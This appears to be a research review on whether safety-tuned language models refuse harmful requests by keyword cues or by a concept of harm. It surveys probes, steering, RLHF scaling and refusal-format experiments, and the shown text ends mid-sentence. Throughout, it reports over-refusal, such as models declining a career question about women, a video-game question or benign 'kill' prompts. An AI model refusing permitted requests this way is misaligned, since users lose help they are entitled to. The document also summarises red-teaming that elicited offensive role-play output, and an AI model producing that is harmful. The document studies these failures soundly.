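# Do Weak Language Models Learn Harmlessness as Surface Cues or as an Understanding of Harm?

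## What it would mean for a model to understand harm

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers build one in stages. The first is pretraining, in which they train the network to predict text from a corpus that now often runs to trillions of tokens. The result, called a base model, has learned grammar, facts and a good deal about how people behave, but it has no settled habit of answering or declining requests. Given a question about picking locks, it may continue with instructions or with a forum member's rebuke, since web pages contain both.

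Developers then train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example requests with the responses they want and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it produces similar responses. In preference training, people or other models compare several responses to the same request, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both methods can teach harmlessness. Such training is usually called safety tuning, and *DANGERLENS* (2026) describes its aim as teaching models to refuse, redirect or otherwise avoid harmful assistance.

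The examples in safety tuning show which requests to refuse but seldom show why. A request for bomb-making instructions contains the word "bomb", it is probably phrased like other requests in the same dataset, and an answer to it could help someone kill people. Only the last of these makes the request harmful, but refusing on any of the three grounds fits the training data equally well. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general hazard of training on many separate datasets, because the data demonstrate a behaviour without showing where it should stop. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary request for web code. They attribute the refusal to financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher", though they concede that nobody can directly observe which features of a prompt trigger a response in a closed model.

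### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that safety tuning links refusal to surface cues, meaning words, phrases or styles that accompany harmful requests in the training data but do not make a request harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of this, calling it "lexical overfitting". It argues that a tuned model often follows a crude rule, such as refusing any request that mentions killing, instead of working out what the whole sentence asks for.

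The rival hypothesis is that the base model already has a concept of harm from pretraining, and that safety tuning mainly teaches it to refuse when that concept applies. *AlphaAlign* (2025) argues that models gain such a concept in pretraining because so much of the text they train on deals with safety. It also suggests that supervised fine-tuning often fails to use this concept and instead trains the model to match keywords like "bomb", so a model can have the concept and still refuse by keyword.

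The two hypotheses can both be partly true of one model. It might refuse whenever either the wording or the meaning of a request seems harmful enough, or it might judge familiar kinds of violence by their meaning and unfamiliar chemistry by its vocabulary. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), a study of child safety in six models, found something like a mixture. Good behaviour in recognised harm contexts did not reliably carry over to requests that looked benign, and for most of the models, adding a single word such as "vulgar" made the responses safer. A model that judged only what suits a child should not have needed the extra word. This evidence is not conclusive, because the added word can change what the user is asking for and therefore what the right response is.

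The mixture may also shift with the strength of the base model. The best reason to expect this is an older experiment on grammar. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published model, which had seen about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using training data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". To find out which rule each model had adopted, they tested it on sentences where the two rules gave different answers.

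Models with little pretraining could represent most of the grammatical features, since they learned the grammatical rule when it was the only one that fitted the data. When a superficial rule fitted as well, they mostly learned that instead. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words consistently favoured the grammatical rule, and it still used the superficial one much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues also added a few training sentences that contradicted the superficial rule. The billion-word models switched to the grammatical rule once these made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. The 10-million and 100-million-word models needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the million-word models never fully switched.

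Recognising harm takes far more knowledge of the world than recognising a verb ending. If anything, that should make a weak model more likely to learn a superficial rule instead. Warstadt and colleagues expected models to need more data to learn a preference for such high-level features than for the ones they tested. But stronger models may still rely on some kinds of shortcut. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), a study of text classification, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was less robust than the 7-billion one when the writing style of reviews gave away the label. Llama 3, which had more and better pretraining data, was not reliably better than Llama 2 either. The study suggests that better models may pick up subtler cues. A strong model could therefore stop reacting to the word "bomb" but still react to the tone in which people usually ask about bombs.

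### A keyword rule that scores 95%

An invented example shows why ordinary accuracy cannot separate the hypotheses. Suppose a rule refuses any prompt that contains a word from a fixed list. If 95 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless prompts contain a listed word, the rule decides 190 of the 200 correctly. On a second test set of 100 pairs, each made of one harmful and one harmless prompt with the same listed word in both, the rule refuses everything and gets half of them right. If the original harmful prompts are reworded to avoid the listed words, the rule answers all of them.

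| Invented test set | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful, 100 ordinary | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 pairs sharing a listed word | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 harmful without listed words, 100 ordinary | 0 | 5 | 47.5% |

The rule is the same in every row. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of the two kinds of error a model has made, so it is useful to measure them separately. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. In the second row harmful compliance is zero, so the model would look perfectly safe if it were tested only on harmful prompts.

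The research often uses three public collections of prompts, which differ in how well a keyword rule would do on them. AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests in which blunt phrases such as "without getting caught" recur. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that over 45% of AdvBench's entries are near-duplicates of another entry.

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, most of which are harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (a running computer program). Röttger and colleagues changed as few words as possible to create 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, for example by replacing "a Python process" with "a person".

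*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 80,000 prompts that a language model produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound dangerous. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The benchmark also includes a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, and about 600 harmful prompts for contrast.

### Four tests

Testing whether a model understands harm requires a practical definition of "understanding". A reasonable one, for safety purposes, is that a model understands harm to the extent that it passes four tests: it still refuses harmful requests when they are reworded with the same intent; it answers harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones; its internal activations predict whether a prompt is harmful better than the prompt's wording does; and changing that internal signal changes whether it refuses.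 The first two tests examine the model's behaviour, and the last two examine its internals. Any of the four can mislead when used alone.

In the rewording test, the experimenter takes a harmful request that the model refuses, removes the alarming words without changing what the requester wants, and checks whether the model still refuses. A model that refuses everything would pass, so the test needs harmless prompts too. Rewording can also make the request itself harmless, in which case answering it is not a failure. A weak model may answer because it does not understand the reworded request, and the experimenter may mistake this poor comprehension for keyword matching.

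A model passes the lookalike test if it answers harmless prompts that sound harmful. A model with no safety tuning passes perfectly, which is why Röttger and colleagues added the unsafe counterparts. They also warn that their suite has only "negative predictive power", meaning that failing it exposes a weakness but doing well does not prove a general strength. Developers can train a model on similar pairs, and it might then have learned only a longer list of cues, with "kill a process" as an exception to "kill".

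Failure does not always mean that the model misunderstood the request. When asked how to kill someone in *Call of Duty*, the original Llama 2 chat model declined to give such instructions "whether in a video game or in real life". It had recognized the harmless setting and refused anyway. That looks more like excessive caution than a misreading, though a model that habitually refused at the word "kill" would also have refused here.

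Errors in the labels matter too. Cui and colleagues compared their three-model vote with expert judgements and found that it labelled 16% of harmful prompts safe. Since few of the rewritten prompts were harmful, they estimate that under 2% of the accepted prompts are harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because choosing prompts that several models refuse also selects harmful prompts that were mislabelled as safe.

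The probe test uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from them. The experimenter records one layer's activations for each prompt as a vector *x*, typically several thousand numbers long. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged and finds weights *w* and an offset *b* such that the score *w·x + b* tends to be high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones.

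The usual measure of success is AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The invented keyword rule, treated as a classifier with two scores, has an AUC of 0.95 on the first test set and 0.5 on the matched pairs.

A high AUC alone does not show that a probe detects harm, because activations also carry information about vocabulary. The probe should therefore be compared with a text-only baseline, a classifier trained only on the text of the same prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tried several such baselines on XSTest. The best used counts of short character sequences and reached an AUC of 0.728, while prompt length alone gave 0.508. Wording therefore partly predicts the labels even in XSTest,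 so the evidence that a probe detects harm is the margin by which it beats the baseline. Tsatsos found such a margin in base models, although it was smaller on OR-Bench prompts.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a probe can mislead without these checks. Wang and colleagues trained probes on instruction-tuned models to tell prompts in well-known harmful datasets from ordinary instructions, and got over 98% accuracy. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same data. The probes did much worse on unfamiliar data. One on Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 99.5% on the kind of data it was trained on to 41.7% on AdvBench. Wang and colleagues then had a model remove the harm from harmful requests while keeping the sentence pattern, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B trained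 with AdvBench still flagged 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench prompts as malicious. It flagged 4% after a further paraphrase broke the sentence pattern.

Those probes had learned phrasing. The same activations could still contain a concept of harm that the probes did not use, because a probe relies on whatever separates its training examples most easily. The probe test is informative only when the wording of the training prompts doesn't reveal which ones are harmful and the test prompts come from a different source. Even then, it shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not whether that information affects the model's refusals.

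The steering test addresses that gap. The experimenter finds a direction in activation space, usually by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. If refusal depends on this signal, adding the direction to the activations for a harmless prompt should make the model refuse. But two different signals can produce the same refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, from a refusal direction, whose strength determines whether a tuned model refuses or complies. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions.

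To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm. For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Without such a test, an experimenter may mistake a direction that controls refusal for a concept of harm. Because the models were already tuned, the result doesn't show which of the two directions existed before tuning. The harmfulness direction also varied between categories of risk, so a direction found with one kind of request may not detect harm in another.

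### Three senses of "weak"

A base model can be weak because it has few parameters, because its developers pretrained it on little text, or because the text was poor. How much each deficit matters depends on the hypothesis. If refusal draws on a concept from pretraining, the content of the corpus should matter even among models of the same size. A large model pretrained on almost no text about injury, fraud or abuse would have little concept of harm for safety tuning to connect to refusal. A small model pretrained on a rich corpus might have a rough form of the concept but lack the capacity to apply it to an unusual request.

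Most studies vary only the number of parameters, largely because developers release models in several sizes and few people outside large laboratories can afford to pretrain a series of models on different corpora. The grammar experiment varied the amount of text instead, but the experimenters also searched for a suitable model size for each corpus, so size may have changed too. Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 changes the amount of data, its quality and the design of the network at once.

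Safety tuning also affects over-refusal, and it can matter more than the strength of the base model. Röttger and colleagues found more over-refusal in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model than in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They suggested that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but they could not check because neither Meta nor Mistral had published its training data. Comparing models of different sizes can therefore show the effect of base-model strength only if all the models had the same safety tuning.

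## Preference training from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

Anthropic came close to meeting that condition in 2021 and 2022, when it ran early safety experiments on models of many sizes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the seven base models, which had 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic pretrained all seven on 400 billion tokens from the same mixture of text, so the small ones were weak only because they had few parameters.

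Developers now pretrain models of a few billion parameters on trillions of tokens, and such a model may well be stronger than the largest model in Anthropic's 2022 experiments, which had 52 billion parameters. The sizes at which behaviour changed in those experiments are therefore poor guides to current models. The trends are still worth studying because model size varied by a factor of 4,000 while most other things stayed fixed.

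### From human choices to a reward

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to chat with a model, usually the largest one, that offered two responses at each turn. In some sessions the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. The main dataset contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

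The next step was to train a preference model, which is a language model with an extra output that gives each response a score *r*. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

*L* = log(1 + e^(*r*_bad − *r*_good)),

which is small when the better response scores well above the worse one. The scores then imply a probability that a person would prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

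A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of about 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

The preference model then replaces the crowdworkers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model answers a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full reward was

*r*_total = *r*_PM − λ·D_KL,

where *r*_PM is the preference model's score and D_KL measures how far the chat model's outputs have moved from where they started. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so low that the penalty probably did very little.

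A chat model trained with a preference model gets a score for each answer but no explanation. If the preference model scores by surface cues, the chat model will learn to write answers that score well on those cues.

### Accuracy and the balance between two goals

Larger preference models predicted the crowdworkers' choices better, but not by much. For helpfulness data alone, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

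accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·ln(*P* / 10¹¹) + 0.015·ln(*D* / 80,000),

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons. With 80,000 comparisons, this gives about 66% for the 13-million-parameter model and 72% for the 52-billion one, where guessing gives 50%. Multiplying the parameters by four adds about one percentage point, roughly as much as doubling the data. Some of the remaining error comes from the people, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

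They did not fit such a formula to the harmlessness data. When they trained on both kinds of data together, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, and larger models did better on both kinds at once.

Model size had a clearer effect on how much accuracy depended on the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in the training data. Bai and colleagues kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, as one would expect, since a model that has learned to favour useful answers will also favour a useful answer about robbing a bank. Between those extremes, the accuracy of larger models depended less on the mix. In a second experiment, they made the harmlessness comparisons count ten times as much in the loss. Accuracy on helpfulness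 fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the response accordingly. Larger models may be better at the first step, separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. But in this dataset, a model could sort most conversations by subject, with hardly any concept of harm, and apply a different rule to each group. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the data and found that the helpfulness conversations dealt with cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness ones contained slurs and the vocabulary of crime. The only topic they shared was the ordinary language of a person talking to an assistant.

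### Flagging harmful requests from activations

Another experiment by Bai and colleagues bears on how hard that sorting is. They wanted to detect harmful requests without showing the detector any. For each helpfulness prompt they recorded the activations at one layer as a vector, and from these vectors they computed a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. They then scored a new prompt with activations *x* by its Mahalanobis distance from the helpful ones:

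score(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

This measure gives more weight to deviations in directions where helpful prompts vary little. Subtracting a second distance, computed from only the diagonal of Σ, worked better in every model and layer.

Detection improved with model size. The best result without any harmful examples was an AUC of about 0.85, from the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues then added ten harmful prompts and trained a linear classifier on the activations. This raised the AUC to 0.94 in the largest model. The 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, about the same as a model 4,000 times its size had reached without harmful examples.

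A plausible explanation is that the 13-million-parameter model's activations carried enough information about topic and vocabulary to tell a recipe from a slur, since a model that small is unlikely to understand fraud or poisoning in any useful sense. Bai and colleagues reported no text-only baseline that would test this explanation. When the method is given no harmful examples, it detects any prompt unlike the helpful ones, and the paper describes harmful prompts as only one kind of these. A harmless question on an unusual subject could also score high.

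If even the smallest model could tell the two kinds of conversation apart fairly well, the small preference models' trouble with the mix may have come more from having to apply two opposed scoring rules than from failing to recognise harmful conversations.

### The cost to general ability

RLHF also changed the chat models' general abilities, and the change depended on size. Bai and colleagues gave the models seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. When the prompts contained no worked examples, training made the small models worse and the 13-billion and 52-billion parameter models better. With worked examples, the two large models did about as well as before training. The same pattern appeared in programming, although the preference data contained almost no code. Bai and colleagues put the turning point at about 10 billion parameters and warned that work on small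 models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models". Other researchers have since measured how such losses vary with size in newer models.

Some of the difference may come from the set-up. The crowdworkers had mostly compared responses written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference models were trained on little text like a small model's. Reinforcement learning was also less stable in the small models, and the multiple-choice format tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores.

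An earlier result suggests that the small models' drop in performance has little to do with harm. Askell and colleagues put 14 example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of each programming problem, without any preference training. The assistant never refused anything in these conversations. The small models wrote worse code with this prompt than without it, while the 13-billion and 52-billion models wrote better code. A missing concept of harm can't explain why the small models did worse here. They seem to have had trouble with the extra demand itself.

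### Human testers against three sizes

The most direct test of harmlessness by size came from Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses from models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each size there were four versions:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt;
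- a model with the 14 example conversations;
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 responses and kept the two that a preference model scored as least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF.

Only the RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, and only on one of two measures, the lowest score that a preference model gave to any response in the conversation. RLHF had trained the models to raise this kind of score, so the measure is biased in their favour. The other measure was the testers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, which showed no clear trend with size for any version. These ratings are also noisy, since agreement was poor to fair when reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again. The evidence for the size trend is therefore weaker than the preference scores alone suggest.

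Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to break at every size, with no trend across sizes. The 2.7-billion-parameter version relied on a preference model of the same size, so a small preference model could evidently pick out safe responses. But Ganguli and colleagues observed that the responses tended to be safe because they were evasive, and choosing the most evasive of 16 answers takes little understanding of harm.

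At 52 billion parameters, testers were relatively successful when they requested non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that these attacks are subtler than, for example, attempts to elicit hate speech. Their own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character. Both weaknesses would be expected in a model that relies partly on familiar signs of harm, but neither test held the intent fixed while changing the words.

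### A missing concept or too little capacity

Two explanations could account for why small models are harder to make harmless. They may not know what harm is, in which case a small preference model would score harmful answers unreliably, and a chat model trained on its scores would be easier to break. Or they may have a rough concept of harm but too few parameters to be helpful and harmless at once, which would produce the same results. Limited capacity more directly explains the sensitivity to the mix and the loss of unrelated abilities.

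Other evidence suggests that weak models lack a concept of harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, asked language models without any harmlessness training to judge whether an assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in 254 conversations. More capable models judged better. Nearly all the users were trying to provoke harm, so the models could not find the answer from the users' alarming words. They could still have relied on the assistant's wording, since an apology is an obvious sign of a refusal. Small models may also have done badly because the task was confusing.

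To choose between the explanations, one could train small and large preference models on harmlessness alone and test them on requests with matched wording but different intent. If the small models still failed, competition between two goals could not be the reason. Bai and colleagues did train models on harmlessness data alone, but tested them on more data of the same kinds, in which topic and harm were correlated. Askell and colleagues came close to testing the effect of rewording. They wrote several paraphrases of many of their evaluation questions, but dropped them because they rarely confused large models, and did not report how small models handled them.

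Large models had little reason to learn a subtle concept of harm either. Bai and colleagues noted that replies like "I can't answer that" probably scored very well on harmful prompts, and that giving them "just requires learning to classify harmful requests". Some of their early chat models recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. In *Constitutional AI*, a 52-billion-parameter RLHF model declined to answer "What is the best career path if you're a woman?" The paper attributes this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. One example doesn't show how often the model over-refused, but it does show that size did not prevent the problem.

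Chehbouni and colleagues later measured refusal rates in small models trained on the same data. They trained three older base models with direct preference optimization, which trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate preference model. They then tested the models with XSTest, whose safe prompts mostly resemble harmful ones. They also trained a second version of each model after removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

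| Base model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe refused, terms removed | Unsafe refused, terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 61.2% | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 44.2% | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 62.5% | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The same base models refused almost nothing when trained only on the helpfulness half of the data. When trained on all of it, each model refused unsafe prompts more often than safe ones, by at least 27 percentage points, so the refusals were not random. This does not necessarily mean that the models recognised intent, since Tsatsos's text-only classifier could also partly separate XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts.

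The identity terms give clearer evidence of a surface cue. Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 terms into the same set of prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of the safe prompts when the term was "African American", 30% when it was "young" and 20% when it was "older". Removing the terms from the training data reduced needless refusals in two of the three models. But refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, so some of the improvement may come from the models refusing less overall.

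The counts also include replies that are hardly refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models often apologised for not understanding the question, which they had learned to do from the data. Of about 4,200 responses that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful, only 12% declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44% were failures, such as nonsense or a request for more information, and the remaining 44% were still harmful. These examples would have been an equally poor guide to harm for a larger base model.

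## The same safety examples taught to base models of 2 to 72 billion parameters

Anthropic's harmlessness data contained too many poor responses to show what a base model would learn from clear ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a fairer test. They gave eight base models with 2 to 72 billion parameters the same well-written refusals, then counted how many harmful requests and how many lookalikes (harmless prompts that sound harmful) each model answered. Their main interest was the form of the refusals, which mattered more than model size.

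### One recipe for eight models

Every model got the same requests to learn from. There were 1,024 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers, and 256 harmful ones from a dataset called Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. Most refusals in that dataset have two parts. A stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" comes first, and a rationale then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim used a larger model to put every refusal into this form, and made three versions of the training set:

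- full refusals, in which the statement comes before the rationale;
- statements only;
- rationales only.

A response that contains only a rationale still doesn't give the user what they wanted. In the rationale-only set, for example, the response to a request for ways to make counterfeit money is that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties.

Kim and Kim tuned the models with QLoRA, a cheap method that compresses and freezes the base model's weights and trains small additions to them. Each weight matrix *W* becomes

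*W*′ = *W* + (16/64)·*BA*,

where only *B* and *A* change during training and their product has a rank of at most 64. This restricts how far tuning can move a model from what it learned in pretraining. Ten passes through 1,280 examples, in batches of 64, come to about 200 updates.

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and a smaller benchmark called MaliciousInstruct. The lookalikes were the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and the 300 in OKTest, a similar collection written largely by GPT-4. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the responses. It counted any attempt to give the requested information as answering a harmful prompt. For lookalikes, it counted any disclaimer as a refusal, even if a useful answer followed.

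The stricter standard makes over-refusal look worse. Kim and Kim applied both standards to one 8-billion-parameter model's responses to XSTest. The model answered 71% of the lookalikes by the strict standard, 81% by the lenient one, and 74% according to human judges. The figures below are therefore comparable with each other, but less so with those of other studies.

### Results by size

The table gives the share of prompts that each model answered. In the harmful columns, the first figure is for AdvBench and the second for MaliciousInstruct. The lookalikes come from XSTest, and the over-refusal rate on them is 100% minus the figure shown.

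| Base model | Harmful, full refusals | Lookalikes, full refusals | Harmful, rationales only | Lookalikes, rationales only | Lookalikes, statements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% / 5% | 47% | 3% / 10% | 66% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% / 3% | 44% | 0% / 3% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2% / 2% | 47% | 1% / 7% | 72% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% / 2% | 37% | 3% / 3% | 65% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1% / 2% | 42% | 2% / 3% | 79% | 53% |
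| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% / 2% | 39% | 2% / 6% | 71% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% / 2% | 50% | 1% / 2% | 75% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% / 0% | 49% | 4% / 6% | 75% | 56% |

Trained on full refusals, Qwen2.5 answered 47% of lookalikes at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion and 42% at 72 billion. The larger Gemma model did slightly worse than the smaller one, and the larger Llama model did 11 points better. Several of these differences could be due to chance, because each percentage is based on 250 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and Kim and Kim report only one figure for each model and format. Switching from full refusals to rationales improved the results of all eight models by 19 to 37 points.

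After training on the same full refusals, Qwen2.5 72B did not answer clearly more lookalikes than the 3-billion-parameter version. It should have if larger base models were more likely to tie refusal to a concept of harm.

Model size may matter more in the other two formats. The 72-billion model gained most from the switch to rationales and had the highest score in the table. It also did far better than the smaller models in its family when trained on statements only, but in that format the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one. Rationales may also have a larger downside for small models. After rationale-only training, the smallest model in each family answered harmful prompts from MaliciousInstruct most often: 10% for Gemma 2 2B, 7% for Qwen2.5 3B and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 2% or 3% for the larger models. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 prompts, so these gaps amount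 to a handful of answers.

The study provides only limited evidence about weak base models. It tested no models below 2 billion parameters, and even the smallest were recent models with extensive pretraining. All the safety examples came from one dataset. The study used the same learning rate and adapter rank at every size, which may not suit 2-billion and 72-billion-parameter models equally well. Low-rank tuning may also hide differences that would appear if all the weights were trained.

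*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) included a slightly smaller model and used a different training mix of 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's data, the latter paired with refusals by GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 answered 73% of XSTest lookalikes at 1.5 billion parameters and 66% at 7 billion. But only 72% of the smaller model's responses to harmful prompts were safe, against 95% for the larger one, so the smaller model may simply have refused less often overall.

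Automatic judges may also be less reliable on small models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), the scores of two such judges, one rating harmfulness and the other compliance, correlated more closely as the fine-tuned models got larger. The paper's speculative explanation is that small models write less coherent responses, which are harder to classify. A difference of a few points between a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model could therefore come from the judge.

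### What a fixed opening teaches

Kim and Kim ran further experiments on the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to find out why the stock statement does so much damage. The models answered fewer XSTest lookalikes with the statement at the start of each refusal (37% to 49%) than with it at the end (54% to 61%).

Length does not explain the difference between training on statements and training on rationales. Rationales cut to their first sentence averaged 98 characters, close to the statements' 89, and models trained on them still answered 69% to 74% of lookalikes.

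A friendly phrase that doesn't mention safety also made the models answer fewer lookalikes. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the share answered fell from between 65% and 75% to between 44% and 55%, which is much of the drop that an apology caused. Using 15 differently worded refusal statements instead of the usual ones helped three of the four models, though none did as well as with rationales alone.

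One explanation is that a fixed opening reduces safety tuning to a choice about the first few words. The model only has to detect whether a prompt resembles the 256 safety examples. If it does, the model writes the opening and then a refusal. A rationale usually begins with something about the request, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", so the model has to at least roughly identify what the user is asking before it writes the first word.

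Two other results fit this explanation. When the rationales named the requested action, the models answered 72% to 83% of lookalikes. When Kim and Kim replaced the action with phrases like "this kind of behavior", they answered 60% to 69%. The other result concerns how certain the models were of their first token, which Kim and Kim measured by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of starting with token *v*, and zero means complete certainty. On AdvBench, the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.04 after full refusals and 1.11 after rationales only. On the XSTest lookalikes it averaged 0.25 and 0.84. After full refusals, the model was close to certain of its opening even for many harmless prompts.

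Kim and Kim then blanked out one token of a prompt at a time to find which ones changed this entropy most. They sorted the results for 79 XSTest lookalikes by hand. After training on full refusals, the influential words were alarming ones such as "kill" in 48 cases, uninformative ones in 24 and informative ones in only 7. After training on rationales only, they were informative in 78 cases. These results strongly support a reliance on surface cues in one 8-billion-parameter model, although a word that changes the entropy of the first token does not necessarily decide whether the model refuses.

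The format of safety examples matters even without any training. Kim and Kim gave untuned base models a prompt with general instructions to be helpful and safe and five example exchanges, three of which dealt with harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 52% of XSTest lookalikes and 4% of AdvBench prompts when those three examples contained full refusals, and 81% and 6% when they contained only rationales. Three examples can hardly teach a model what harm is, so the base model could presumably already recognise blunt harmful requests, and the form of the examples affected how broadly it applied that ability.

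### Attaching the refusal to one word

Kim and Kim also tried to create a surface cue on purpose. They took 256 harmful requests, each containing one of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and paired them with rationales. They then made five versions of this training set, in each adding refusal statements only to the requests with one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. They tested the models on 50 lookalikes for each word, including harmless questions about shooting photographs or goals.

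The table shows the share of lookalikes answered, averaged over the five words. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, is the average for lookalikes whose own word had no refusal statement in training when one of the other four words did.

| Base model | No statements in training | Statement attached to the same word | Statement attached to a different word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 61.2% | 72.3% |
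| Mistral 7B | 76.0% | 56.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.8% | 47.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2% | 44.4% | 52.5% |

Attaching the statement to a word reduced the share of lookalikes answered for that word by 6 to 28 points in all 20 combinations of model and word. Kim and Kim describe the results for the other words as comparable to those without any statements, which is a little generous. Llama answered 60% of the "money" lookalikes when no training example had a statement, 42% when the statement went with any of the other four words, and 36% when it went with "money". Most of that drop did not depend on attaching the statement to "money". Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and puts the effect of the word itself at about 8 to 15 points.

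That is still a clear effect from about 51 examples, especially in fairly capable base models whose pretraining text must have contained plenty of harmless uses of "shoot". The models still answered roughly half of the lookalikes that contained the chosen word, so they did not adopt a pure keyword rule. Kim and Kim did not repeat the experiment at 2, 3, 70 or 72 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether weaker base models form such links more easily.

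### More refusals, and a better-tuned version of the same base

Adding safety examples is an obvious way to try to make a model more discerning. With stock statements it did the opposite. Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, and the share of XSTest lookalikes that Llama 3.1 8B answered changed as follows:

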